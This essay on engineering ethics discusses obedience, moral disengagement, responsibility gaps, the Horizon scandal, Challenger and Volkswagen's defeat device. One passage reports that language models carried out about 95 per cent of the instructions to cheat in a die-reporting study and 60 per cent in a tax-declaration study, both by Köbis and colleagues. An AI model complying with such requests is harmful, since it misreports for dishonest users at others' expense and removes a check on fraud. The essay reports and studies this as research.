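In *Obedience to robot. Humanoid robot as an experimenter in Milgram paradigm*, Grzyb and Maj had either a professor or a humanoid robot give the instructions in a shortened version of Milgram's experiment, with twenty participants in each group. Obedience was very high in both groups, with no detectable difference between them. Science in Poland reports that 90 per cent of participants followed every instruction. The procedure stopped at the tenth switch, 150 volts, so it did not test whether people would continue to the higher voltages in Milgram's original experiment.

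With groups of 20, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. SWPS University, where the researchers work, later reported 63 per cent obedience to a robot supervisor and 75 per cent to a human one in an ordinary work task, and people worked more slowly for the robot. In both studies a university had put the robot in charge, so participants may have been obeying the university. A fraud score has the same sort of backing, since the caseworker knows that her employer bought the software and expects her to use it. (Automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's output instead of looking for evidence, is a different thing, and can occur without any order.)

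People can also hand a dishonest act over to a machine. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, paid participants according to the die rolls they reported, one cent for a one and up to six cents for a six, over ten rolls. Some reported for themselves. Others had to let a program report for them, and the researchers varied how they instructed it. In the first study, with 597 people, and a second with 801 in which delegation was optional, the share who were honest was:

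- about 95 per cent when people reported the rolls themselves;
- about 75 per cent when they wrote a rule for each possible roll;
- about 50 per cent when they chose a set of example reports for the program to learn from;
- about 15 per cent when they turned a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

To cheat by writing rules, a person has to tell the program to report a two as a six. With the dial, she only has to favour profit over accuracy, and the program produces the false reports. The comparison is a little unfair to the people who used the dial, since Köbis and colleagues counted any setting short of full accuracy as at least partial cheating. Even so, engineers constantly give software goals and examples instead of explicit rules. An engineer who sets a fraud model to maximise the money recovered may end up with one that flags people who are unlikely to appeal, without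 ever having written that rule.

Köbis and colleagues then had 390 people write instructions in ordinary language and passed them to human agents and language models. Human agents carried out about 25 to 40 per cent of the instructions to cheat fully, although refusing cost them money. The models carried out about 95 per cent in the die task and about 60 per cent in a similar task about declaring income for tax. The models were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Newer models have replaced all four, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current systems. A firm ban on misreporting, added to the end of the user's instruction, reduced compliance more than a general reminder about honesty.

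The people writing the instructions asked machines for no more cheating than they asked of humans in the die task, and for only slightly more in the tax task. Humans and machines differed more in whether they complied. A dishonest manager with human staff has to find people willing to help, and most people in these experiments were not. Replacing staff with software that complies removes the check that their unwillingness provides without anyone having to design it.

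Delegation to other people can have similar effects. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* describes an earlier experiment in which people who could choose someone to divide money for them tended to choose whoever would give away the least. But the paper's own study used a game in which a group must contribute enough to avoid a shared loss, and there people became more cooperative when they handed decisions to artificial agents. So the effect of delegation depends on what people are delegating and what they have to say to do it.

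### From an hour in a laboratory to a career

These experiments are good evidence that the way a task is arranged can change what people do. Milgram changed who pressed the switch, Köbis and colleagues randomly assigned people to an interface, and the differences in behaviour were large. Such differences are hard to explain by people with weak consciences happening to end up in one group.

The percentages do not carry over to a workplace. A participant meets strangers for an hour and then goes home, while a caseworker has a salary, colleagues and perhaps twenty years of similar decisions. She might get used to doing harm, but she also has time that Milgram's participants lacked to reread a file, ask a friend, complain to her union or meet a family whose payments she stopped. A laboratory experiment can't easily test which has more effect over a career.

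Over such a period, people also have to explain their actions to themselves. The psychologist Albert Bandura held that most people have moral standards and feel bad when they break them, but can switch off that feeling for a particular act. He called this moral disengagement and described eight ways of doing it. The example of euphemism below is real, and the others are invented.

| Mechanism | Example in technical work |
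|---|---|
| Moral justification | An engineer accepts many false fraud alerts because the system "protects honest taxpayers". |
| Euphemism | Volkswagen engineers called the software that cheated emissions tests the "acoustic function". |
| Flattering comparison | A developer of face recognition points out that a rival's product misidentifies twice as many people. |
| Displacing responsibility | A programmer says that the client chose the threshold. |
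| Diffusing responsibility | Five teams each build one part, and none of them regards the wrong decisions as its own. |
| Ignoring consequences | A team counts the claims it flags and never asks what became of the families. |
| Dehumanisation | Staff talk about claimants only as "high-risk records". |
| Blaming the victim | A designer says that the family should have appealed in time. |

Bandura and two colleagues tested part of this in 1975. Students gave stronger shocks when they shared the decision with others, and when they had overheard someone describe the recipients as little better than animals.

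The list is useful but easy to misuse, because a statement that fits it may be true. Fraud does cost honest taxpayers money, and a rival's product may be worse. Before calling such a statement disengagement, a critic has to show that the act is wrong. Otherwise the theory becomes a way to dismiss anyone who defends their work. The programmer who names the client may also be telling the truth, but he is mistaken if he thinks this settles whether he is responsible too.

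### Bauman on acts without moral weight

In *Modernity and the Holocaust* (1989), the sociologist Zygmunt Bauman argued that modern bureaucracies weaken their members' sense of responsibility by dividing acts into tasks that seem morally neutral. No single task in a factory that makes napalm looks like burning a child. Each worker answers to a superior for doing his task well, and this technical responsibility replaces moral responsibility. In an office like that of MacIntyre's railway official, people discuss whether a schedule is accurate, but not whether it is good or evil.

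Bauman relied on Milgram's experiments, which he took to show that cruelty grows with social distance. But 16 of 40 participants gave the maximum shock with the learner in the same room. The Holocaust poses a similar difficulty for his argument, because German units and their helpers shot well over a million Jews at close range, including those killed by Reserve Police Battalion 101 at Józefów, and no division of labour hid from these men what they were doing.

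Other critics have objected to his picture of the bureaucrat. Paul du Gay, in *In Praise of Bureaucracy* (2000), defended the impartial official as a moral achievement and argued that the Nazis had attacked the civil service's ethic of impartiality. In *The Business of Genocide* (2002), the historian Michael Thad Allen found that many of the engineers and managers who ran the SS's construction and slave-labour businesses believed in the Nazi cause and brought their convictions to their technical work.

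Bauman's account can explain why a clerk or supplier at the edge of a harmful system asks no questions, but not why somebody at its centre set it up. The account also concerns what an organisation discusses, which the organisation can change. A fraud team that had to report each month on the families it wrongly accused would find it harder to treat accuracy as purely technical.

### Anders and the Hiroshima airman

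The German philosopher Günther Anders argued in *The Obsolescence of Man* (1956) that we can now produce far more than we can imagine or feel. A person might help to kill a hundred thousand people, imagine ten of them dead, and mourn perhaps one. Fear and remorse fail just when the harm is largest, so if someone feels no guilt, we can infer little about what they have done.

Anders saw people turning to computers to relieve them of decisions. He called these machines "conscience automata" and pictured them humming as they took over responsibility while people stood by and washed their hands. He repeated a story, which may not be accurate, that the American government overruled General MacArthur during the Korean War by putting the decision to a computer. Anders noticed that people may treat a calculation as having settled a moral question that nobody asked, though his term is misleading if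 it suggests that a computer has a conscience.

We can know that causing a hundred thousand deaths is wrong without being able to feel them all, and we can calculate that a 2 per cent error rate on a million claims means 20,000 wrong decisions. Anders would reply that such knowledge moves hardly anyone to act. He wanted people to exercise their imaginations until their feelings came closer to matching what they were able to do.

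In 1959 the philosopher Günther Anders wrote to Claude Eatherly, who seemed to feel responsible for the bombing of Hiroshima although he had not dropped the bomb. Eatherly had piloted the aircraft that flew ahead to the city on 6 August 1945 and reported that the weather was clear enough to bomb. After the war he forged cheques, broke into post offices and spent long periods in a psychiatric hospital in Texas. Anders told him that his distress was a sign of moral health, because he was trying to take in a deed in which he had played only a small part. He called Eatherly "guiltlessly guilty", and later contrasted him with Adolf Eichmann, who had used his place in the machine as an excuse. Anders and Eatherly published their letters in 1961 as *Burning Conscience*.

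In *The Hiroshima Pilot* (1964), the American journalist William Bradford Huie argued that Eatherly's troubles had causes other than guilt, and that the account of a guilt-stricken airman had developed years later with the help of admirers. Ronnie Dugger's *Dark Star* (1967) is more sympathetic to Eatherly. Because the two books disagree, his crimes are weak evidence about his conscience, and he was in any case unusual. Paul Tibbets, who flew the aircraft that dropped the bomb, always said that he had no regrets.

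If the remorse in Eatherly's letters was sincere, whenever it began, then people can feel responsible for a killing even when they were several steps removed from it. Physical distance alone is also an inadequate explanation, since drone crews may watch a target closely from thousands of miles away. But Eatherly could learn what had happened to Hiroshima from any newspaper, while an engineer who sets a threshold that cuts off a few hundred families may never learn that they exist.

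## Many contributors and the question of who answers

An engineer who learns that her threshold cut off a few hundred families may still wonder how much of it was her doing. A manager asked for the threshold, a supplier provided the data, a lawyer approved the plan and a caseworker pressed the button. The political theorist Dennis Thompson, in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), called this the problem of many hands, in which so many officials contribute to what a government does that it is hard to say which of them is responsible for the result.

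Thompson thought it was a mistake to blame only the person at the top, who may have known little about what happened further down. He also objected to blaming the whole organisation, since that treats a clerk who protested the same as one who lied. He wanted to judge each official by what they contributed, what they knew or should have known, and how much pressure they were under. On this view, nobody becomes less blameworthy just because others are also to blame.

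It can be hard to judge who should answer for a harm when many failings contributed to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the Therac-25 overdoses to causes including software errors, inadequate testing, exaggerated claims about reliability, bad interface design and poor follow-up of accident reports. The overdoses contributed to three deaths, but each failing might have killed nobody on its own.

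In a responsibility gap, investigators could learn everything that everyone did and knew and still find nobody they could fairly hold responsible. This differs from a case of many hands, where several people may be to blame and a good enough investigation could work out who.

Voting can make it unclear who is responsible for a decision. Suppose three managers agree to release a fraud-detection model only if it is both accurate and lawful, and they vote on each point separately. Ann thinks it is both. Bob thinks it is accurate but unlawful, and Cal thinks it is lawful but inaccurate. Each point gets two votes out of three, so they release the model, although Bob and Cal both think they shouldn't. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025) cites a proof by Braham and van Hees that procedures of this kind can avoid both gaps and "fragmentation" of responsibility only if a single person decides. In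 practice, Bob and Cal could object after seeing the result, so they have more influence than the voting rule gives them.

### Programs that nobody fully understands

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, warned in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) that large programs grow through patches added over many years. By the time an organisation depends on one, most of the original programmers have left, and no person or small team can understand how it works. The organisation then makes decisions by rules that nobody knows explicitly and that it can't safely change, because any substantial change might break the program.

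Weizenbaum thought this made it easy for people to disclaim what they did with computers. He quoted an American admiral who complained, about false reports that hid the bombing of Cambodia, that the military had become slaves to computers. But people had set up the Pentagon's computers to produce those reports.

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum named four barriers to accountability in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996):

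- **Many hands.** Teams, managers and suppliers each contribute a part.
- **Bugs.** People treat errors in software as a natural hazard, like bad weather, and so excuse those who could have prevented them.
- **Blaming the computer.** A clerk says that the computer made a mistake, and nobody looks further.
- **Ownership without liability.** Software companies claim the rights of owners but use their licences to disclaim responsibility for harm.

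She wanted the profession to set a standard of care, so that people could tell an unavoidable bug from one caused by carelessness. She also favoured strict liability, under which makers pay for harm whether or not anyone can prove they were careless.

### What Fujitsu's engineers knew about Horizon

The British Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system, in its branches in about September 1999. ICL, which later became part of Fujitsu, built and ran the system. Horizon recorded each sale and calculated how much cash and stock a branch should have. If the branch had less, the Post Office treated the difference as a real loss. It held subpostmasters, who ran the branches under contract, liable for the money and prosecuted many of them.

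About 555 claimants sued the Post Office over its Horizon system, and Fraser, the High Court judge who managed the case, ruled in their favour. In *Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"*, Fraser (2019) called the system extraordinarily complicated. It began as a joint project with the welfare department to pay benefits. The department withdrew, and the system acquired many additions as the Post Office offered more services, much as Weizenbaum had described. In *High Court critical of approach to evidence in Post Office litigation*, the claimants' own barristers, Green, Donnelly and colleagues (2020), report that Fraser found numerous problems with Horizon.

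Some people knew about the faults, so complexity does not explain everything that followed. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025), under the retired judge Sir Wyn Williams, found that some Fujitsu employees had discovered before the launch that Horizon could show losses that did not exist. Williams was also satisfied that a number of Post Office employees, some of them senior, knew this or should have known it. The Post Office still maintained that the data was always accurate, and relied on it for prosecutions in England and Wales until 2013. Courts wrongly convicted many hundreds of people, and the Post Office wrongly held many thousands liable for imaginary losses.

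Gareth Jenkins, a senior Fujitsu engineer, gave evidence for the prosecution at the trial of Seema Misra, a subpostmaster. In November 2010, when she was eight weeks pregnant, the court sentenced her to 15 months in prison. Jenkins had told the jury that he would expect staff to complain to the help desk if a computer problem caused losses, and that this might lead Fujitsu to investigate. In June 2024 he admitted to the inquiry that he had not looked at Misra's own calls to the help desk, according to The Independent's *Ex-Fujitsu engineer was ‘happy’ with evidence he gave at subpostmaster’s trial*. He also apologised after the inquiry's lawyer questioned him about his emails, including one from March 2010 in which he wrote that Misra saw an article about Horizon's unreliability and "decided to jump on the bandwagon".

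The inquiry also asked Jenkins whether Fujitsu staff could alter branch accounts remotely, since a subpostmaster might face charges over a change someone else had made. The Independent's *Ex-Fujitsu engineer denies knowing ‘gory details’ of Horizon remote access* reports that he knew about remote access and had always known it was "theoretically possible" to mistake Fujitsu's changes for a subpostmaster's. But he said he learned only in 2018 that the two could be indistinguishable. Ian Henderson, a forensic accountant, says Jenkins described such changes to him in 2012, but Jenkins doubted he would have done so.

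Jenkins said he did not recall receiving a 2005 letter that set out the duties of an expert witness. When the inquiry showed him an email sent to him the following year with the letter attached, he replied that he had probably skimmed it. The Independent's *Former Fujitsu engineer says Post Office ‘tried to put words in my mouth’* quotes him saying that he had not seen giving evidence as different from his daily support work. This may be his most revealing remark about conscience. An engineer doing support can reasonably stop after finding no fault at one branch, but a witness in a criminal trial has to consider what he has not checked, because someone may go to prison based on his answer.

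He denied hiding problems with Horizon and said he had felt happy with his evidence at the time. ITV News' *Ex-Fujitsu worker denies hiding issues at pregnant sub-postmaster's trial* (2024) reports that he was sorry about what happened to Misra, but thought it was due to the Post Office's behaviour and "wasn't purely down to me". Even if he was not solely responsible, he can still be held responsible for his part. On Thompson's view, that depends on what he knew, what he ought to have found out and what he told the court. At the time of the report, police were investigating him on suspicion of perjury and perverting the course of justice.

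No court or inquiry has yet settled how much blame each person deserves. Williams wrote that individuals at both companies, and the companies themselves, had behaved in a "wholly unacceptable" way, but the law does not let him decide anyone's criminal or civil liability. He also left the evidence about who knew what to later volumes. In July 2026 he said in *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams* that he would publish the remaining five volumes together and was still some months from finishing. In November 2026 Rowe reported in *Police 'focussing on 15 suspects' in Post Office Horizon scandal probe* that detectives had more than 50 persons of interest and were still preparing files for prosecutors. The police had 135 investigators and thought they needed 210.

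### Nissenbaum's barriers in the Horizon case

Fujitsu divided knowledge of the faults among its staff. Jenkins said he never had an overview of all the bugs, because a database assigned each one to the relevant person. Subpostmasters reported problems to a Post Office help desk, which Jenkins now thinks was bad at passing them on. In its closing statement to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2024), the Post Office said its junior employees had not felt able to raise problems with their superiors. Someone could still have put this knowledge together, and Aquinas would have asked why those with reason to suspect a fault did not try.

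Bugs became a barrier to accountability in two ways. Jenkins was confident, "possibly wrongly so", that Fujitsu fixed problems quickly, so he treated them as routine work. The Post Office's closing statement describes a belief that Horizon had no bugs and that user error or dishonesty explained any problem. Both beliefs gave engineers and managers little reason to ask whether a bug had already put someone in prison.

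Nissenbaum had expected people to blame the computer, but the Post Office defended it and blamed the people who used it. English criminal courts made this easier by presuming that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence otherwise. Such evidence was hard for a subpostmaster to find without access to Fujitsu's records.

As for ownership without liability, subpostmasters had to pay for years for the errors of a system that they neither owned nor could inspect. Fujitsu had built and operated the system, but the claimants in the 2019 case had sued only the Post Office. Computer Weekly's *Fujitsu UK pays staff bonuses* reports that a Fujitsu executive told a parliamentary committee in January 2024 that the company was "morally obligated" to contribute to the cost. By May 2026 it had paid nothing, while taxpayers had funded over £1.5 billion in redress. Fujitsu may still have to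 pay, as the former subpostmaster Lee Castleton is suing both companies, according to Computer Weekly's *What will the Post Office scandal bring in 2026*.

Horizon is therefore a poor example of a responsibility gap. The software followed instructions that people had written and did not learn, and some of those people knew that it could go wrong. But a subpostmaster in 2005 could easily have thought that nobody was responsible for the missing money, since neither company would admit to a fault. An apparent responsibility gap may be a case of many hands that nobody has investigated properly.

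### The argument that nobody is responsible

The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the term in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). His argument concerns machines that change their own behaviour as they learn from experience, and it runs roughly as follows:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they can control it and foresee what it will do.
2. When a machine learns, neither its makers nor its users can fully control it or foresee what it will do.
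3. So neither its makers nor its users are fully responsible for what it does.
4. The machine cannot be responsible either.
5. So for some of the harm it does, nobody is responsible.

Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered. Its programmers may have warned the army that it could attack the wrong targets, and they could not have predicted this decision. The commander sent it into battle but did not choose the target. Nobody can meaningfully punish the machine, because it cannot suffer. Sparrow thought a just war requires someone to be responsible for the deaths in it, so he concluded that armies should not use such weapons.

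To test the premises on a less dramatic case, suppose a benefits office uses a fraud model that retrains itself every month. The model learns to associate several changes of address in a year with false claims, and it starts stopping payments to women who have fled violent partners. No engineer wrote that rule, and nobody in the office expected it.

The second premise, that learning takes away control and foresight, is only partly true of this case. The engineers could not foresee which women would lose their money, but they could estimate how often the model would be wrong. They also chose the data and let the model retrain without anyone checking the result, though they could have compared its decisions each month with those of experienced caseworkers. *Towards Requirements Engineering for GenAI-Enabled Software* (2025) similarly argues that generative AI acting on a person's behalf weakens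 that person's knowledge and control without removing either. Still, even careful engineers may miss a kind of harm that nobody has thought of.

### Responsibility for releasing the system

For those cases, critics dispute the first premise. A man who lets a dangerous dog run loose in a park cannot predict which child it will bite, but he is to blame because he knew it might bite somebody. Likewise, an engineer who knows she cannot predict what a model will do knows something relevant to whether she should release it. Sparrow considered a version of this reply and accepted that an officer who fires artillery is responsible for shells that miss, but he thought it became less fair to hold the officer responsible as weapons selected more of their own targets. However, the dog's owner is still largely to blame even though the dog chooses whom to bite.

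*Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) goes further and calls the gap a "mirage" that people create when they attribute partial agency to a system that has none. Designers remain responsible for how they built the system, organisations for where they use it, and operators for checking its results. This division is sensible, but it doesn't prove that someone is to blame for every harm. An earthquake has no agency either, and sometimes nobody is to blame for the damage. The division also brings back the problem of many hands, since a system may have hundreds of designers.

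According to this reply, an engineer's main duty comes before release. She has to judge how much she doesn't know, for example by asking which groups are missing from her test data, who would notice an unexpected harm, and how quickly the office could switch the model off. If nobody can answer, she has a reason to object, even though she can't name anyone the model will hurt.

### Answering without being at fault

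Suppose the engineers did all of this and the model still cut off the women in refuges. Perhaps nobody deserves blame, but the women can still want an explanation. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) sets out four responsibility gaps that the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci distinguish for this reason. There may be nobody to blame, nobody who can explain the decision to those it affected, no explanation to the public from its institutions, or nobody with the awareness, ability and motivation to prevent harm. An organisation can close the last three by giving people duties and the means to carry them out. Matthias's argument, if it works, mainly establishes the first gap.

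Trystan Goetze thinks that engineers have duties even when they are not at fault. In *Mind the Gap* (2022), Goetze compares them to parents, who apologise and put things right when their toddler breaks something in a neighbour's house. The parents can't treat the damage as if a stranger had caused it. Goetze calls this relation, in which it is unclear where one agent's agency ends and another's begins, moral entanglement. *From Model Performance to Claim* (2024) explains that entanglement is stronger where the connection is more central to a person's identity. Parents, for example, are more entangled with their toddler than citizens are with a state that does wrong.

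If Goetze is right, an engineer who hears about the women in refuges should help find out what happened, acknowledge her part in making the model, and work to put things right, even if she is satisfied that she was careful. Many decent people feel this way about harm they caused by accident. Goetze's view also lets someone apologise without claiming the whole fault, though it would not settle whether Jenkins was at fault for his own evidence.

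The test of identity is harder to accept, because a devoted engineer who regards the model as her life's work would owe more than a contractor who wrote half of it and never thought about it again. Goetze could answer that the professional role creates the tie, whatever the contractor feels. But then a very large team raises the old difficulty, because each of 300 engineers may be only a little entangled, and the women may hear from none of them.

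To solve this, Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens proposed in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare* (2015) that a high-ranking person could agree in advance to answer for whatever an autonomous weapon does. In the benefits office, a named director could do the same for the fraud model. The women would know whom to ask, and the director would have a strong reason to check the system before agreeing.

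However, agreeing to take the blame does not make a person blameworthy, any more than a mother becomes a thief by offering to go to prison for her son. The proposal works better as a way to make someone answerable, with a duty to explain and repair. Its value also depends on who signs. If a junior engineer accepts responsibility for a model that she has no power to withdraw, her employer gains someone to blame, which does very little for the women. In conscience, she should refuse to sign until she has that power. A director who already has it would find it harder to justify refusing.

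### Whether some gaps are welcome

John Danaher accepts that machines can create responsibility gaps, but argues in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022) that some are worth having when every option wrongs or fails somebody. A hospital with one ventilator and two patients who need it will leave one of them without it, however well the doctor chooses. People sometimes deal with such choices by pretending that one option was right. If they face the loss honestly, they may suffer for years over something they could not have avoided. Handing the choice to someone else only moves the burden to them. Danaher suggests that a machine could make the choice without suffering, sparing the doctor some of that burden.

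His claim is limited, since he also thinks that delegation has drawbacks and that people should sometimes bear the responsibility themselves. But somebody still has to decide how the machine will rank patients. An engineer who gives priority to those with the most years to live has made the tragic choice for thousands of people in advance, probably with less distress than the doctor because she will never meet them. The doctor's relief may be real, but it is not clear that the machine has made the choice without a human being.

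Organisations can also use the argument as an excuse. They can call a choice tragic when it is only expensive to make well, and use the software to hide their part in it (what some philosophers call agency laundering). Stopping payments to women in refuges was not a tragic choice, because the office could have paid someone to read their files. An engineer who accepts Danaher's argument therefore has to ask whether a better-funded office would face the same choice, and she has no good reason to welcome the responsibility gap if it would not.

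## Engineers whose warnings are overruled

An engineer who concludes that a system is not ready can rarely stop its release herself. She tells a manager, who may listen carefully and release it anyway. What she should do then depends partly on the kind of objection she made.

Professional judgement is the use of trained knowledge to decide a case that rules alone don't settle. An engineer who warns that a fraud model will wrongly stop payments to one family in fifty is objecting as an expert, and better data could prove her wrong. If she says that her profession's code forbids her to certify a model she hasn't tested, she is objecting as a member of that profession, and any competent colleague ought to agree. She might also object from private conscience because she thinks it wrong to cut off poor families by computer, however accurate the model is. Good engineers may disagree with her about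 that.

A manager can reasonably weigh an engineer's technical estimate against the drawbacks of delay, but he can't release her from her profession's code, and he has no special knowledge of right and wrong. So if she puts a moral worry in purely technical terms, perhaps because that sounds more respectable at work, she presents it as the kind of concern he may properly overrule.

### The night before the Challenger launch

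The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after its launch on 28 January 1986, and its crew of seven died. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the booster rockets, which Morton Thiokol built for NASA. Two rubber O-rings were supposed to seal each joint. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* reconstructs how Thiokol's engineers tried to delay the launch.

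Since December 1982, NASA had classed the O-rings as a part that had no back-up and whose failure could destroy the shuttle. Gas had leaked past them on earlier flights. After the coldest of these, in January 1985, when the rings were at about 53°F (12°C), the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly found coal-black grease between them. That July he sent a memo about the joints to Bob Lund, Thiokol's vice-president of engineering. The company set up a task force, but Boisjoly later said it lacked resources and management support, according to GlobalSpec. NASA's booster manager, Lawrence Mulloy, put a formal constraint on further launches because of the damage, then waived it for six flights in a row.

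On 27 January 1986 forecasters expected about 26°F (−3°C) at launch time. Cold rubber hardens, and Boisjoly compared sealing the joint with it to shoving a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. If the first ring sealed too late, the second might no longer be able to seal at all. At a teleconference that evening the engineers presented their data, and Lund recommended that NASA not launch below 53°F. The recommendation lasted about two hours:

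1. George Hardy, a senior NASA engineer, said he was appalled by it, though he would not launch against Thiokol's advice. Mulloy argued that the data didn't justify a new temperature limit on the eve of a launch, and that such a limit might delay the flight until April.
2. Joe Kilminster, Thiokol's booster manager, asked for five minutes to confer in private. The break lasted half an hour.
3. Jerry Mason, the most senior Thiokol manager present, said that they had to make a management decision. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnie Thompson went through the evidence again with photographs and a sketch, and stopped when nobody seemed to be listening.
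4. Mason told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat.
5. Four managers, including Lund, decided to recommend the launch. Kilminster read their reasons to NASA. A NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke.

Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, argued with NASA officials there during the break. He said he wouldn't want to tell a board of inquiry that he had approved a flight outside the limits the motor was qualified for. But Hardy recalled that McDonald also repeated a point in favour of launching, that the second ring would be in position to seal. Mulloy thought his own level of management had settled the matter and did not report it to the officials who gave final approval. The Commission thought it highly unlikely that these officials would have launched if they had known all the facts.

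### Whether Lund lacked courage

In the familiar version of the story, Lund knew better but gave in to pressure and acted against his conscience. Boisjoly's account, published by the Online Ethics Center, gives this some support. He remembered Mason asking in a low voice whether he was the only one who wanted to fly. In a harsher version, the managers gambled with seven lives to keep to a schedule, which would mean they had no conscience about it.

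The sociologist Diane Vaughan rejected both versions in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). As Psych Safety summarises her argument, the managers broke no rules and did not knowingly gamble with anyone's life. She called the process the normalisation of deviance. Engineers found damage that the design did not allow for and officially recognised it as a danger. They then studied it, found reasons to think the remaining margin was adequate, and declared the risk acceptable. When the shuttle came back safely, they judged the next damage against what they had accepted last time instead of the original design. Vaughan's later chapter *System Effects* adds that anomalies occurred on many parts of every mission, so O-ring damage was a much weaker signal at the time than it seemed after the accident.

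Boisjoly's testimony fits this account. He told the Commission that he had been comfortable with flying at the temperatures of earlier launches, although some of those flights had damaged the O-rings. He objected to launching at lower temperatures. When NASA asked him to quantify the danger, he couldn't, and someone pointed out that gas had also leaked on a flight at 75°F. The design writer Edward Tufte argued in *Visual Explanations* (1997) that one graph of all the flights, including those without damage, would have made the danger of cold obvious. Boisjoly and three co-authors later replied that Tufte had confused air temperatures with O-ring temperatures and expected the engineers to plot data they did not have.

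If Vaughan is right, the managers' consciences were working but misinformed. By Aquinas's standard, that would not excuse all of them, since someone who waives the same constraint six times has reason to ask why it is there. Her account also explains the years before the launch better than the half-hour in which Thiokol changed its mind. Lund testified that Thiokol had always had to prove to NASA that it was ready to fly. That evening the managers tried instead to prove that the motor would fail, and when they couldn't, they approved the launch. Lund said he noticed the switch only days later.

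Lund had an interest in saying that the burden of proof had been reversed, but Boisjoly described the same reversal. It made the engineers' lack of data a reason to launch rather than to wait. Lund may have been both misinformed and afraid, since pressure from a customer gives a person a motive not to notice such a change. An engineer can guard against this by asking who has to prove what before a review begins.

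### How managers regard moral objectors

Promotion ordinarily involves being asked to think like a manager. The sociologist Robert Jackall spent several years in the early 1980s interviewing managers at large American companies for *Moral Mazes* (1988). One former executive told him that what is right in a corporation is "what the guy above you wants from you". MacIntyre had found executives similarly divided between their roles.

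Jackall told other managers about a financial executive he calls Brady, who had discovered that senior people were manipulating the company's accounts. Brady reported it, and the company fired him. The managers mostly didn't see this as a moral problem. They thought Brady had broken the practical rules of the job, such as dropping a matter when your boss wants it dropped and never going around your boss. They also thought he had plenty of excuses for doing nothing.

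The managers disliked moral objections partly because of their effect on colleagues. A manager has to work out what his superiors want and adapt when that changes. If a colleague objects on principle, he has to take a side, and she may hold him to it later. He may also wonder whether she will keep quiet about his own compromises. This helps to explain why an engineer's friends at work sometimes avoid her after she has objected, even if they agree with her.

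Jackall studied only a few companies, and what managers say about a stranger's case may differ from what they would do in their own. His findings are still a reason to doubt that a company can get honest warnings just by asking for them. Mason told the Commission's staff that NASA's remarks made little difference to him and probably affected the engineers more, because managers deal with people all the time. He seems to have heard NASA's anger as routine bargaining, while Lund took it as a sign that he himself had missed something.

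### Volkswagen's defeat device

In 2006, Volkswagen engineers developing a diesel engine for the American market could not meet the limits on nitrogen oxides with their design. They knowingly wrote software that recognised official emissions tests and fully cleaned the exhaust only during them. Regulators call such software a defeat device.

According to the statement of facts Volkswagen accepted when it pleaded guilty in an American court in 2017, engineers objected in autumn 2006 to software that recognised when a car was being tested. Their supervisors supported them, and they took the matter to a more senior manager, who decided to go ahead and told them, in effect, not to get caught. Some years later, engineers suspected that cars were breaking down because they stayed in test mode on the road. Their superiors had them make the software better at recognising a test, partly by checking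 whether anyone was turning the steering wheel, and told them to destroy the document that explained the problem. In August 2015 an employee told California's regulators about the software, against his superiors' instructions.

Volkswagen paid a criminal fine of $2.8 billion. An American judge sentenced James Liang, an engineer who had helped develop the software, to 40 months in prison. Oliver Schmidt, a manager who had misled regulators, got seven years, and wrote to the judge that he felt "misused by my own company". In Germany, courts gave Rupert Stadler, the former head of Audi, a suspended sentence in 2023 and convicted four more former managers and engineers in 2025, sending two of them to prison. Martin Winterkorn, Volkswagen's former chief executive, denies the charges against him. His trial began in 2024 and soon stopped because of his health.

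Normalisation of deviance explains little about 2006, because the engineers who objected recognised the software as cheating from the start. The idea of a silenced conscience fits that year much better. Normalisation may explain more about the later years, when the remaining problem was how to make the software work well. Liang's prison sentence also shows that a superior's decision does not protect the engineer who carries it out, even when the superior has heard objections and insisted, as Weber required.

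### What the professional codes require

Under the code of the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) in the United States, an engineer whose judgement is overruled in circumstances that endanger life or property must notify her employer or client and "such other authority as may be appropriate". Members of the IEEE, an association of electrical and computer engineers, promise to promptly disclose anything that might endanger the public or the environment, but its code doesn't specify to whom. Under the 2018 code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), computing professionals must report signs of risk. If their leaders do nothing, it "may be necessary" to blow the whistle, but only after careful thought, because a mistaken report can also do harm. The code also says that people should deploy a system whose future risks they can't reliably predict only if they reassess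 it frequently. The benefits office that let its fraud model retrain every month without checking it would break this rule.

Boisjoly had told his employer, and Thiokol's client was on the telephone, so he had met most of what the NSPE code requires. It is harder to say whether he should also have tried to reach the officials above Mulloy. He told the Commission that management has a right to hear an engineer and then decide, and that he saw no point in doing more. That attitude is right for a disagreement about cost, but the NSPE code requires more when lives are at risk. However, the code gives an engineer little help in finding the appropriate authority late at night.

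In *Thinking Like an Engineer* (1991), the philosopher Michael Davis used Lund's case to explain the purpose of a code of ethics. Lund was a manager, so it is not obvious why he shouldn't have thought like one. Davis answered that a code is an agreement among engineers to put safety first, which makes it easier for each of them to resist an employer because the others would resist too. When Lund chose to think like a manager, he gave up that protection for everyone under him. On this view, the excuse that somebody else would have signed also fails, at least if that person is an engineer who keeps to the code.

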